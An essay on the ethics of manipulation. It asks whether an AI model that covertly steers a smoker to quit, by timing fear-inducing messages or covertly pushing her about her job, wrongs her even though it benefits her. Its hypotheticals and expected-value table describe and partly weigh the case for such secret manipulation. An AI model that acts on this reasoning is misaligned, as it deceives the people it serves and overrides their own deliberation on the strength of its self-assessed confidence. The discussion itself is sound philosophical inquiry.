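# Whether manipulation is wrong only when it harms, once an AI could manipulate people for their own good

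## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Manipulation is influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion and that works by trickery, by pressure or by bypassing a person's reasoning. Guilt trips, nagging and misleading advertisements are familiar examples. Manipulators mostly benefit themselves at their target's expense, so in ordinary life wrongful manipulation is usually also harmful, and few people have had reason to ask whether harm is all that makes it wrong. An artificial intelligence (AI) that predicted people well and aimed at their good could routinely practise beneficial manipulation, which leaves its target better off than they would otherwise have been.

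Suppose a woman wants to stop smoking but keeps putting it off. She talks every day to an AI assistant that knows her habits and predicts her reactions well. Left alone, she would go on smoking for years. The assistant might do any of four things.

- Version A: it gives her evidence. It sets out what smoking is likely to do to her and how much quitting would help, and it answers her questions.
- Version B: it asks first. She agrees to receive emotional reminders, photographs of her daughter among them, whenever she is about to buy cigarettes.
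- Version C: it asks nothing. It secretly times true messages about smokers who died young, so that they arrive late in the evening, when she is tired and her fear for her daughter runs well ahead of the facts. She quits, and she is glad.
- Version D: it uses the same technique, at the same hours and with the same fear, to sell her an expensive air purifier that she does not need.

It is easy to approve of the evidence in version A and to condemn the sale in version D. Version C is harder to judge, especially when compared with the sale. Anyone who condemns the sale has to say whether they object to the wasted money, the selfish motive or the method. If they object even partly to the method, that objection also applies to the secret messages that got her to quit in version C.

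### What manipulation is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) divides the subject into two questions: which forms of influence are manipulative and what they have in common (identification), and when and why manipulation is wrong (evaluation). The answers constrain each other. For example, if manipulation includes every influence except coercion and rational persuasion, and is always wrong, then it is wrong to dress up for a job interview, because wearing a good suit on one day gives the interviewer little reason to believe anything about what the applicant is usually like.

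A definition can also settle the moral question too early. If "manipulation" meant wrongful influence, version C would be either wrong by definition or not manipulation at all. The philosopher Allen Wood argues for a related reason that such words should describe facts about an influence, which can then count for or against it. Most philosophers share his preference, and their definitions fall into three main groups.

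On one family of accounts, manipulation involves getting around the target's reason. In an influential account of this kind, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Version C fits, because the woman sees the messages but knows nothing about their timing or the purpose behind it. Nagging and guilt trips fit badly, since their targets usually know what is going on. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence would include too much, such as graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which many people would not call manipulative even when the pictures add no new information. Massimo Renzo more recently proposed that manipulators interfere with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it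 for the wrong reason. Version C closely fits the second possibility.

A second family of accounts treats manipulation as trickery, of which lying is one form. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares belief, desire and emotion to levers, each with an ideal setting. A person's beliefs should be true, and the ones she attends to should be relevant. Her desires should follow what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should fit the facts and draw her attention to what matters most. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting, which can be done with true statements. In one of Noggle's cases, Jack and his partner Jill disagree about whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds her that her employer may be about to lay people off, so that she will be too anxious to resist him.

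Version C is less clear-cut than Jack's trick, because a mother's smoking affects her daughter's future and some fear is appropriate. It counts as manipulation on this account because the assistant picks the hours when the woman's fear is greater than the facts warrant. The same sentences might be a fair warning at noon. The case is also odd because the woman already believes she ought to quit, so the assistant pushes her fear away from its ideal setting in order to bring her desire closer to its ideal setting.

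The third family treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced and could refuse, but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. Most writers who discuss such cases claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate, so trickery could be another.

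No definition of manipulation has won general agreement. Some philosophers define it as trickery or pressure, while others, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, deny that any list of conditions can capture it. Some definitions also require intentions that an AI may not have, though on Michael Klenk's account it is enough that the influencer disregards whether its method shows the target any reasons. Despite these disputes, giving evidence is not manipulation on any of the accounts, and the secret messages and the sale are manipulation on at least two. The reminders in version B are the doubtful case because they work on emotion, but openly and at her request.

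### Harm, wronging and paternalism

In this report, an event harms a person overall if and only if it makes things go worse for her, on the whole, than they otherwise would have gone. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account of harm, and the definition here follows *Harm* (Hanna 2015). By this test, the sale harms the woman because it leaves her poorer and gives her nothing useful in return. The secret messages do not harm her, because without them she would have kept smoking.

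The words "on the whole" matter because a person can suffer a harm in one respect, called a pro tanto harm, and still be better off overall. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* gives the example of a football player who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The twisted ankle is a pro tanto harm even if she is better off overall for having scored. The frightened evenings in version C are also a pro tanto harm.

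One awkward result of the account bears directly on an AI that could do people good. Someone who withholds a benefit also leaves another person worse off than they might have been. Taken literally, the definition therefore implies that an assistant harmed the woman if it could have frightened her into quitting but held back out of respect for her. Most people would resist that description, and rival accounts of harm exist partly to avoid such results.

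To wrong someone is to treat them in a way that gives them a justified complaint, whether or not it harms them. The seller of the air purifier both harms and wrongs the woman. The dispute is over whether the assistant wrongs her in version C. Her being glad does not settle it, because a brainwashed person would also be happy in hindsight, as Byrnes (2026) points out in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. The woman's case is milder than brainwashing, since she wanted to quit before the messages began.

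Paternalism is interfering with or steering someone for their own good without their consent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on paternalism, Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without consent, and only because of a belief that this will improve the other's welfare. Secret messages leave the woman free to buy cigarettes, so arguably they don't interfere with her liberty. *Internal and External Paternalism* proposes a broader condition that includes interference with a person's decision-making. Under that condition, version C is paternalistic. Version B is not, because she agreed, and the sale is not, because nobody made it for her sake. Some manipulation is therefore paternalistic, but the two are not the same. A law that forces drivers to wear seat belts for their own safety, for example, is paternalistic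 but involves no manipulation.

### Grades of wrongness

Manipulation could be wrong absolutely, pro tanto or presumptively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the differences with a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and an interrogator who could manipulate her into revealing where it is. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, he must not do it, whatever happens to the city. Few philosophers accept that. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, there is always a moral reason against it, but stronger reasons can outweigh that one. The interrogator may then manipulate her, though he ought to prefer an honest method if one would work as well. If manipulation is presumptively wrong (the usual term is "prima facie"), the presumption can fail completely in a case like this, and then he has no moral reason to look for an honest method.

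Marcia Baron holds that manipulation is both presumptively and pro tanto wrong. The presumption fails for some manipulation, such as a feint in sport, which is therefore not wrong at all. Where the presumption holds, the manipulation is wrong only pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh the wrong. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, but he counts many small kindnesses as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier.

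For the smoker, the choice between these grades depends on a comparison with version A. If the evidence would have worked just as well and just as fast, was there a moral reason to prefer it, apart from sparing her some bad evenings? Someone who answers yes thinks that version C is at least pro tanto wrong, but can still accept that secret messages would be justified if evidence had failed and her life depended on it. So an objection to beneficial manipulation need not imply that the assistant should have let her go on smoking.

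### Three meanings of "reduces to harm"

Someone who says that the wrongness of manipulation reduces to harm could be making any of three claims. The matching claim is that manipulation is wrong exactly when it harms. The explanatory claim is that harm makes it wrong and nothing else does. The checking claim is that a decision-maker, such as a regulator, a judge or an engineer who sets the rules for an AI assistant, should look only for harm. The matching claim could be true without the explanatory one if harm and wrongness happened to go together. The checking claim is advice, and it could be good advice even if the other two claims were false.

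Version C may be a counterexample to the matching claim. The woman ends up better off, so if the assistant still wronged her, some manipulation is wrong without being harmful. That would also count against the explanatory claim, because a harm that did not occur cannot explain the wrong. Manipulation can also be harmful without being wrong, which is another problem for the matching claim. A poker player who bluffs an opponent out of a large pot leaves the opponent worse off but, within the rules, does nothing wrong.

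According to the encyclopedia, there are few if any defences of the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. It cites as evidence the debate over nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive influences that steer people towards better choices. Critics who call a nudge manipulative do not withdraw the charge when they learn that it helps people. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) likewise allows that a nudge that benefits its targets may be undesirable on balance if it undermines their autonomy. This is evidence about what philosophers find plausible, and a determined defender of the view can reject it by denying that the assistant did anything wrong.

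Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only when it harms could also widen the notion of harm. Perhaps losing control of one's own decision is bad for a person in itself, so version C did harm the woman. But she would still be better off on the whole, unless that loss outweighs years of healthier life. A defender could instead count harm in just one respect as enough, and point to her frightened evenings. But this probably doesn't capture the complaint, because she might still object to the secrecy even if the messages had worked without distressing her.

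The checking claim is independent of all this. A regulator could agree that the assistant wronged the woman and still look only for harm, because harm is easier to prove or because harmless wrongs are too slight to be worth a fine. Conversely, an engineer who thinks that welfare explains every wrong might still forbid an assistant to manipulate anyone, on the grounds that it will often misjudge what is good for people.

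European law comes close to separating the explanation from the check. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique also materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* are non-binding, according to the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. They ground the ban in autonomy, well-being and human dignity, but treat significant harm as an essential condition. One of their examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, is nearly version C. The Commission puts it outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The Commission adds that the chatbot makes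 no hidden attempt to influence decisions beyond promoting healthy habits, which is odd because subliminal techniques are hidden.

The guidelines also contain examples similar to the other versions. In the Commission's view, an AI system that teaches a language by subliminal means is not manipulative if it operates openly and the learner freely consents. This is close to the reminders in version B. A system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy does manipulate them, like the assistant in version D. But the ban would apply to that system only if the harm were significant, and one unnecessary air purifier might not be enough. Other European Union law still applies in all these cases, so a system that falls outside the ban is not necessarily lawful.

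People ordinarily distinguish evidence from secret pressure when the influencer and the target are about equally able to predict and understand each other, a condition called cognitive parity. According to the argument from lost parity, the better an AI can model a person, the less sense it makes to say that it is or is not manipulating her (a step that Byrnes defends), because evidence and well-timed fear are both inputs with predictable results. That would leave only the outcomes to judge.

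## The view that only welfare counts

People who hold the welfare-only view judge an influence solely by how it affects people's welfare. They would probably approve of the secret messages that got the woman to stop smoking, because she ended up better off, and they would condemn the sale of the air purifier only because she ended up worse off. The assistant used the same technique both times, and they wouldn't object to the technique itself in either case.

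The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the best-known statement of this position in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), though he does not hold it himself. He counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation, and he thinks such influence can insult people's autonomy and dignity. A welfarist, as he describes the position, cares about those insults only so far as people feel them, for instance as humiliation. For a welfarist, he says, the norm against manipulation is "a kind of heuristic", a rule of thumb that generally works well but can lead to serious errors when the manipulator is well informed and sincerely wants the other person's good.

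### Why choosers usually know best

The rule of thumb rests on a claim about knowledge that Sunstein takes from John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who were both writing mainly about coercion. Mill argued for leaving adults to run their own lives partly because nobody else cares as much about how a person's life goes or knows as much about it. When society overrules her, he argued, it relies on general presumptions that may be false or, even if true, may not fit her case. Hayek argued that planners cannot know most of what the people they plan for know, and he thought this "irremediable ignorance" was the chief basis of the argument for liberty.

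Sunstein extends the point to manipulation. A manipulator doesn't forbid anything, but he subverts how a person would have weighed the considerations, which she usually knows better than he does. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein calls this the "utilitarian claim for agency". People generally know whether they like chocolate or vanilla, and manipulation bypasses that knowledge.

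Manipulation is also a warning sign, because someone with good advice can usually just give it. If he uses trickery instead, a likely explanation is that the advice serves him and that the other person would reject it if she examined it. So Sunstein asks of any supposedly kind manipulator, "why not try to persuade them?" He accepts that there can be good answers. There may be no time, the person may be a small child or very ill, or the facts alone may not work. For example, graphic warnings on cigarette packets might save many lives that a plain statement of the risks would not.

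Sunstein then removes both worries by imagining a manipulator like an idealised parent, who cares only about the people being steered, knows everything relevant and never makes a mistake. He says welfarists should celebrate such a manipulator. His one qualification is that people who find out may hate being manipulated, and their unhappiness reduces welfare. Secrecy avoids that loss only until people find out. Sunstein gives the example little weight, because real manipulators are unlikely to be benevolent or all-knowing.

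An AI that knew the woman well would make the example more realistic, but it would weaken some of Mill's reasons much more than others. The complaint about general presumptions would lose most of its force, since an assistant that talks to her every day would not be judging her by an average. It would know when she buys cigarettes and what went wrong the last time she tried to quit. Her advantage in knowing her own circumstances would shrink too, though much of what matters to her may never come up in conversation. The concern about motive would remain, because an assistant could predict her perfectly and still serve the interests of the company that sells air purifiers. Sunstein's question about persuasion would become harder to answer, because the assistant can go through the evidence as often as she will listen, without running out of patience or explaining it badly as a human friend might.

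Some people rejected Mill's claim that choosers know best long before AI came along. In *Manipulated as a Way of Life*, a reply to Sunstein, the psychologist Eldar Shafir (2015) calls the claim "absurd" in the light of behavioural research. In one experiment he cites, a South African lender sent its clients loan offers at randomly chosen interest rates. Among male clients, a picture of a smiling woman in the corner of the letter increased take-up as much as cutting the monthly rate by 4.5 percentage points. These men were probably not drawing on special insight into their own good. Shafir concludes that context shapes every decision, so nobody gets the manipulation-free choice that Mill's followers want to protect. He argues that if well-meaning people hold back, less well-meaning people will do the steering, so he wants the well-meaning to be more willing "to manipulate for the good".

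Sunstein gives similar evidence in the interview. He says university students would want perhaps $50 or $100 to give up social media for a month, but would pay to be off it if everyone else in their group were off it too. Their continued use is therefore little evidence of whether social media makes their lives better.

This evidence that people often choose badly does not show that any particular manipulator would choose better for them, and Shafir grants that finding someone with the right incentives and experience is "no trivial matter". His step from unavoidable influence to deliberate influence is also open to challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man named Jones on a subway train so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. On his way to a job interview, Jones spots a rival for the job and bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The fact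 that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse Jones, and a welfarist can agree because Jones harmed his rival. If the train had been heading away from the interview and Jones had bumped him off it for his own good, the rival might well have thanked him, but he might also have felt entitled to a warning instead of a shove. The dispute is about whether he would have been entitled to one.

### Sorting good manipulation from bad

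Sunstein's definition classes an influence as manipulative whether it helps or hurts. In *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (2016) looks for a definition that shows why manipulation should matter to a welfarist. (Marcia Baron, who thinks manipulation presumptively wrong, is a different author.) For him, good reflection is actively open-minded and helps a person achieve her own goals. On his account, manipulation is bad because it aims to prevent such reflection or the choice it would have produced. Getting people to think is therefore not a defence by itself. A car salesman who asks a keen buyer to list everything she likes about the car prompts plenty of reflection, but only the kind that bolsters an option she already favours.

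The sale of the air purifier clearly fails this test, since the woman would have realized that she did not need one if she had thought about it with an open mind. The secret messages are harder to judge. She already believed that she ought to quit, so they led her to the choice she would have made after good reflection. But the assistant sent them when she was tired and afraid, which looks like an attempt to keep her from thinking. Whether they fail the test would depend on what she would otherwise have done at eleven at night.

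If she would otherwise have smoked a cigarette on the balcony rather than reviewed her habits with an open mind, the messages prevented no worthwhile reflection. This kind of test would let an AI steer people a good deal, as long as it steered them towards goals they already had.

Eric Posner, a law professor who also replied to Sunstein, would judge government manipulation by its effects on people's welfare. Sunstein describes one argument that fits this approach. Tobacco companies spent decades manipulating people into smoking, so a government that frightens people out of smoking may only be countering manipulation with manipulation. He also reports the reply that the companies' wrong does not excuse the government's. He denies that a democratic vote would settle the matter, because people object to being manipulated as individuals, and telling them that a majority wants to manipulate them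 does not answer their objection.

The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, who denies that manipulation is even typically bad, gives welfarists a different kind of support. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that none of the features that might make manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also argues that manipulation is not inherently bad, because human life depends on it. It is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. For example, a host might steer a shy guest towards someone who shares her hobby and let her think they met by chance, because announcing the plan would spoil it.

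If Cohen is right, not every act of manipulation is bad in some respect, so a welfarist doesn't have to explain away any such badness. But Cohen does not hold that only welfare counts. He accepts that manipulation is often bad, and in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025) he defends it partly on the ground that politeness and the protection of privacy, which are ways of respecting people, often require it. Someone who thought that only welfare mattered would not need to show that manipulation can be respectful. Cohen's argument also depends on a broad definition of manipulation. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that people ordinarily use the word to express disapproval, and that even a neutral definition would leave us to explain why the wrongful cases are wrong.

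### Adding up a single act

On the simplest form of the welfare-only view, an individual act is wrong if and only if the influencer could have done something else with better results. This standard is stricter than requiring that the act do no harm. If evidence would have got the woman to quit just as quickly and without the frightened evenings, the secret messages were the wrong choice, even though they left her better off.

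Smoking is an easy case because hardly anyone doubts that quitting would be good for her. Suppose the assistant also comes to believe that she should leave her job. It could steer her covertly, which always works, or it could make its case openly and let her decide. Leaving is worth +10 to her if the assistant is right about what is good for her and −30 if it is wrong. These numbers and all those that follow are illustrative.

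Let p be the probability that the assistant is right. Covert steering is then worth 10p − 30(1 − p), or 40p − 30, and it breaks even at p = 0.75. If open persuasion works 60% of the time when the assistant is right and 20% when it is wrong, open persuasion is worth 6p − 6(1 − p), or 12p − 6.

| Probability that the AI is right | Covert steering | Covert steering, less 3 for lost trust | Open persuasion |
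|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −2 | −5 | 2.4 |
| 0.80 | 2 | −1 | 3.6 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 6.6 | 5.88 |

Steering does more good than persuasion when p is above about 0.857. At p = 0.95, steering does 8 units of good and persuasion does 5.4. If lost trust reduces the good from steering by 3, steering does only 5 units at that p, and it does more good than persuasion only when p is above about 0.964. A reduction of 3 could represent a one-in-ten chance that she finds out and loses 30 units' worth of help from an adviser she no longer believes.

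Mill's claim about knowledge explains why the woman accepts 60% of good advice but only 20% of bad advice. She knows things about her life that the assistant does not. At p = 0.95, letting her decide loses 3.8 in expected benefit because she rejects some good advice, and avoids 1.2 in expected harm because she rejects most bad advice. If she could not tell good advice from bad and accepted 60% of both, persuasion would be worth only 60% as much as steering, so steering would be better whenever its expected benefit exceeded its expected harm.

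The result depends just as much on how well the assistant argues honestly. If open persuasion worked 90% of the time when the assistant was right, and still 20% when it was wrong, it would be worth 8.25 at p = 0.95. That is more than covert steering would be worth even if it caused no loss of trust. So whether an AI's greater ability favours manipulation depends on whether the AI gets better at convincing people of what is true or at convincing them of anything.

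Several things are missing from this sum:

- **Other people.** The woman's daughter depends on her salary, and users of other assistants may lose trust when they hear about this one.
- **Errors in p.** The assistant supplies its own estimate of how likely it is to be right, and how well real systems judge their users' good is a question for evidence. If one system steers a million people at p = 0.95, it steers about 50,000 of them wrong, perhaps all in the same way.
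- **Second chances.** After a failed attempt at persuasion, the assistant can learn from her objections and try again. Covert steering gives her no occasion to object.
- **Changes in what she wants.** Steering may alter her preferences, and then it is unclear whether the old or the new ones should set the score.
- **Any complaint that is not a loss of welfare.** If the assistant wrongs her by going behind her back, nothing in the sum registers it.

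A welfarist can add terms for everything on this list except the last item, wronging someone as such, because adding that would mean giving up the view that only welfare counts.

### Adopting a firm rule

These sums are easy to get wrong, so many welfarists would rather people didn't do them case by case. The philosopher R. M. Hare set out the best-known version of this view in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He distinguished a critical level of thinking, at which we compare consequences knowing all the relevant facts, from an intuitive level, at which we follow fairly simple principles and feel bad about breaking them. We choose the principles at the critical level, then follow them because anyone who is short of time, badly informed and biased in their own favour does better by sticking to them than by calculating. A firm rule against manipulation could be one of these principles, even if only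 welfare matters in the end.

Hare contrasted ordinary people with an imaginary "archangel" who has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses, and who therefore would not need intuitive principles. A benevolent and very capable AI would resemble the archangel, so the usual reasons for the rule against manipulation would not apply to it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a two-level theory will restrain such an AI.

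But the people who build and regulate AI systems are not archangels, and they cannot easily tell whether they have made one. This favours a rule against covert steering. If an AI reports being 97% sure and is right that often, the rule leaves the user only 0.16 points worse off, since steering is worth 5.8 points and persuasion 5.64 once lost trust is counted. If the AI is right only 90% of the time when it reports this confidence, the rule leaves her 1.8 points better off. The rule is therefore worth having if the chance of such overconfidence is more than about 8%. The case for it weakens as AI improves, however. With a perfectly reliable AI, the rule would leave each user 1 point worse off per decision, or 4 points if steering did no damage to trust.

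A decade after calling the norm a heuristic, Sunstein moved towards a rule, writing in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025) that it was time to recognise a moral right against manipulation. In *Manipulation As Theft*, he holds that welfarists should endorse this right along with Kantians, who object that manipulation fails to respect people as agents. The welfarist argument is still the one from Mill and Hayek, that manipulators replace the choices of people who are "likely to have epistemic advantages" with those of outsiders who are likely to lack critical information (Sunstein 2025, *Evaluating Manipulation*). This argument supports a general right, but it fails wherever the outsider knows more.

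He is more cautious about the law. He thinks a general legal ban would be vague and too broad, so he would begin with the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in schemes that take people's money and time. In all these examples, the target loses something. A law limited to such practices might well cover the seller of the air purifier, but it would not cover an assistant that secretly helped someone to stop smoking.

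### Counting autonomy as part of welfare

A welfarist could also say that being manipulated is bad for a person in itself, whatever its effects. *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* (Sunstein, 2016), a reply to commentators, allows for this view. Sunstein says that dignity might be a component of welfare or a wholly independent value, but that nobody who overlooks it will understand what is wrong with manipulation.

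In *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, Fehige and Wessels (2019) show how such a view could work. They are welfarists who judge each act by its results, and they define a person's welfare as the fulfilment of her desires, taking account of their number, strength and duration. A desire is fulfilled when what she wants is the case, whether or not she knows it. In their example, Mary wants to stay in touch with her real life, so secretly connecting her to a machine that gives her endless pleasure would harm her, even though she would never find out.

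Fehige and Wessels apply this to false beliefs. Most people want, for its own sake, not to be mistaken. When someone deceives Mary, her false belief, together with her desire not to be mistaken, is already a harm, apart from any harm it causes later. The smoker is in a similar position if she assumes that the late-night messages reach her by chance. If she also wants to make up her own mind about smoking, the assistant frustrates that desire, however well things turn out.

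This account may explain the wrong in terms of harm, or it may just call the wrong a harm. One test is whether the objection still applies to a person who does not mind being steered. Fehige and Wessels accept that people could lack the desires in question, and that this objection to deceiving them would then disappear. They regard that as a merit, because respect for truth regardless of what people want would turn truth into an idol. Another test is whether the loss can be made up. On their view it can, since one frustrated desire is weighed against others. In the job example, with p = 0.95 and no welfare loss from lost trust, counting autonomy would make persuasion the better choice only if being steered in itself lowered her welfare by more than 2.6.

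So their account passes both tests and reduces the objection to a matter of welfare, but it gives the critic of manipulation much less than she wanted. The smoker's frustrated desire becomes one more pro tanto harm, and if years of good health outweigh it, the critic has no objection left. A theorist might insist instead that losing control of a decision harms even people who do not care about it, and that no benefit can compensate for it. That would only relabel the judgement that manipulation wrongs people as an infinite harm. An intermediate position holds that control over one's life is good for everyone, whether or not they want it, but can be outweighed by other goods. This is still a theory of welfare, but its defender needs a reason to include control other than the wish to get a particular verdict about manipulation.

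Even the version based on desires faces a difficulty. The woman may want not to be steered because she thinks steering would wrong her. Her desire counts towards her welfare equally whether or not she is right about that, so the theory can take account of her objection without showing whether it is justified.

Fehige and Wessels also weaken the older argument that choosers know best. They point out that many desires are dispositions, including dispositions to want something if one imagined it vividly and calmly, and that people don't have special access to all of them. Someone else may see more clearly what a person would want, and an AI might be able to do this. But Fehige and Wessels mention this to complain that large parts of the economy make a business of deceiving people about their own desires. A system able to see what the woman really wants would also be well placed to mislead her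 about it.

### Why almost nobody reduces the wrong to harm

The encyclopedia remarks that few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. This is partly because of how the view is worded. Even committed welfarists would reject it, because they care about everyone's welfare and not only the target's. Suppose a man's friend manipulates him into leaving his sick wife, and he is happier for it while she is miserable. On any ordinary welfarist view, the friend acted wrongly. Welfarists would approve, however, of an interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing a bomb, even if this harms the terrorist.

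The main objection also applies to welfarists. If only harm to the target could make manipulation wrong, then manipulating people for their own good would never be even pro tanto wrong. Most people find this implausible, and counting effects on third parties does not solve the problem in cases where no third party is affected.

Welfarists can reply that we should expect people to find their view implausible even if it is true. Nearly all the manipulators anyone has met were selfish or badly informed, so people have good reason to develop a strong dislike of manipulation and no reason to make an exception for all-knowing benefactors. Hare would add that we should not want to lose this dislike, because a person who felt nothing when he manipulated his friends would soon do it for worse reasons. We may also be unable to believe that a manipulator makes no mistakes, even when an example stipulates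 it, and then our discomfort is a response to a risk that the example was supposed to exclude.

This explanation of the intuition is reasonable, but it would work equally well if the intuition were correct. Experience with bad manipulators could have taught people to notice a real wrong that good manipulators also commit. People's reactions afterwards don't clearly favour either side. Sunstein observes that people who discover they were manipulated tend to feel used and to ask why they weren't allowed to decide for themselves. He also accepts that people may be grateful for a deception meant purely for their benefit. The woman who stopped smoking could easily feel both. A welfarist can explain her gratitude, but has to say that if the assistant weighed the benefits and harms correctly and had no better way to help her, her question about why she wasn't allowed to decide matters morally only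 because of the distress that prompts it.

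## The view that manipulation wrongs people as reasoners

When the woman asks why the assistant didn't let her decide for herself, she may be complaining about something other than distress. On the agency view, manipulation wrongs people by misusing or bypassing their capacity to act on reasons. If that is right, the secret messages would have wronged her to some degree even if she had never found out about them, had never had a frightened evening and had lived twenty years longer because of them. Supporters of the agency view disagree about what a manipulator does to someone's reasoning. Their disagreement hardly matters for the air purifier sale, which is plainly wrong on any version of the view, but it matters a good deal for the secret messages.

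### Reasons as levers

The view descends from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must not treat people merely as means to our ends. Thomas Hill, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, finds in Kant's discussion of respect the idea that we should reason with others instead of working on them with "nonrational techniques". Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it moves the person. A manipulator who discovers that his argument is unsound will keep using it as long as it works, whereas an honest arguer would drop it.

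Mills defines manipulation as offering people bad reasons disguised as good ones. This definition fits the secret messages poorly, because they are true and smokers' early deaths are a good reason to quit. Her remark about levers fits them much better, since the assistant chose eleven at night for its effect, not because the facts were more relevant then. Noggle made a related complaint in 1996, that a definition in terms of bad reasons misses some manipulators, who work on desires or emotions without trying to persuade anyone of anything.

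Kant seems to have had a very intellectual idea of rational agency. A view that stuck closely to it might rule out every appeal to emotion, including the photographs of her daughter that the woman asked for in version B. Modern defenders therefore need a way to tell good appeals to emotion from bad ones.

Allen Wood, in his 2014 essay on coercion, manipulation and exploitation, argues that manipulators subvert the ways of choosing that people would themselves endorse if they thought about it clearly. The wrong lies in the damage to how a person chooses, so it can occur even when the result is excellent. To apply this to the secret messages, we would have to know whether the woman, thinking clearly, would endorse settling the matter late at night, while frightened, at an hour someone else had picked. Some smokers would accept any method that works, and Wood's account would then give them little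 to complain about. Others would want to quit for reasons they had examined.

Patricia Greenspan similarly suggests that manipulation is perhaps justified only if the target endorses the process as well as the end. She thinks a depressed person whom somebody cheers up might well endorse both. This condition is demanding because being glad about the result isn't enough to meet it.

A person's endorsement of the process doesn't always count either. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes someone who offers to give away an ornament because her family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself. She stands by the offer on reflection, yet accepting it still seems wrong. An assistant that had talked to a user every day for years might likewise have shaped the user's ideas about how people should make decisions. The user's approval of its methods would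 then be weak evidence that they were acceptable.

### Whose ends the manipulator serves

*Exploitation* (Wood 1995) describes exploiting a person as making use of her by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which degrades her. The air purifier seller makes use of the woman by taking advantage of her tiredness. The assistant takes advantage of the same tiredness to get her to stop smoking, but it is less clear that the assistant makes use of her.

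Massimo Renzo argues that a benevolent manipulator does use people. *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025) says that manipulators rely on a person's capacity to respond to reasons rather than bypassing it. The secret messages work only if the woman thinks about her daughter, draws a conclusion and throws her cigarettes away. A drug that the assistant slipped into her coffee to remove the craving would work without any of this, and would wrong her in some other way. In Renzo's view, manipulation is wrong because the manipulator takes over a person's capacity to act for reasons, turns it against itself and uses it for the manipulator's own ends. Since Kant thought rational agency was central to our humanity, this is an unusually literal case of using someone's humanity as a means.

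One objection to this view is that a paternalistic manipulator serves the target's ends. Renzo replies that someone who manipulates you so that you reach one of your goals does treat your happiness as his end, but doesn't treat you as a rational agent who is free to choose whether and how to pursue it. "I am still imposing my end on you," Renzo writes, where the end is that you reach your goal.

This reply is most convincing where the person hasn't made up her mind. If the assistant secretly steers the woman out of her job, it chooses an end for her that she might have rejected. In the smoking case, she already wants to quit, so the assistant imposes only how and when she does it. She might have preferred to use nicotine patches, wait until after the holidays, or quit without being terrified. She is entitled to make those decisions, but making them for her imposes much less than choosing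 the end itself.

A doctor who sets out honest evidence also wants his patient to quit, and nobody thinks he imposes an end on her. The difference must be that she adopts his end only if she finds his reasons good enough. But then saying that the assistant imposed an end on the woman adds little to the older complaint about its method. The assistant took away her chance to consider the case for quitting now and reject it.

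Renzo's definition also depends on which reasons he means, a problem the encyclopedia raises for all accounts of this kind. The messages helped her respond to her reasons if those are the facts that count in favour of quitting, but interfered if they are the considerations she would have weighed in calm deliberation. It is also unclear whether she acted for the wrong reason, because her fear was exaggerated but her daughter's future was a good reason to quit.

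### Mistakes on the way to a wise choice

Noggle's 2025 book *Manipulation* argues that all ordinary manipulation works by inducing mistakes. The theory grew out of his earlier picture of levers with ideal settings. Trickery leads people to adopt faulty mental states, such as a false belief or an unwarranted fear. Pressure leads them to act against their own better judgement, like a parent who buys a child a phone to stop the nagging while still thinking it a bad idea. On this account, manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad.

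On this view, steering someone to a true belief and a wise choice is not manipulation if she makes no mistake on the way. In the 1996 paper, Noggle says that moving someone towards her ideal settings is a kind of counselling even when the method is non-rational. A psychologist who uses conditioning to align a patient's desires with what the patient believes she has reason to do is practising therapy. If the woman had grown numb to the danger of smoking, an assistant that sent her a vivid story to raise her fear to the level the facts warrant would be counselling her. Noggle adds that we can still criticise a counsellor for being pushy or cruel, or for not respecting someone's right to reject the advice.

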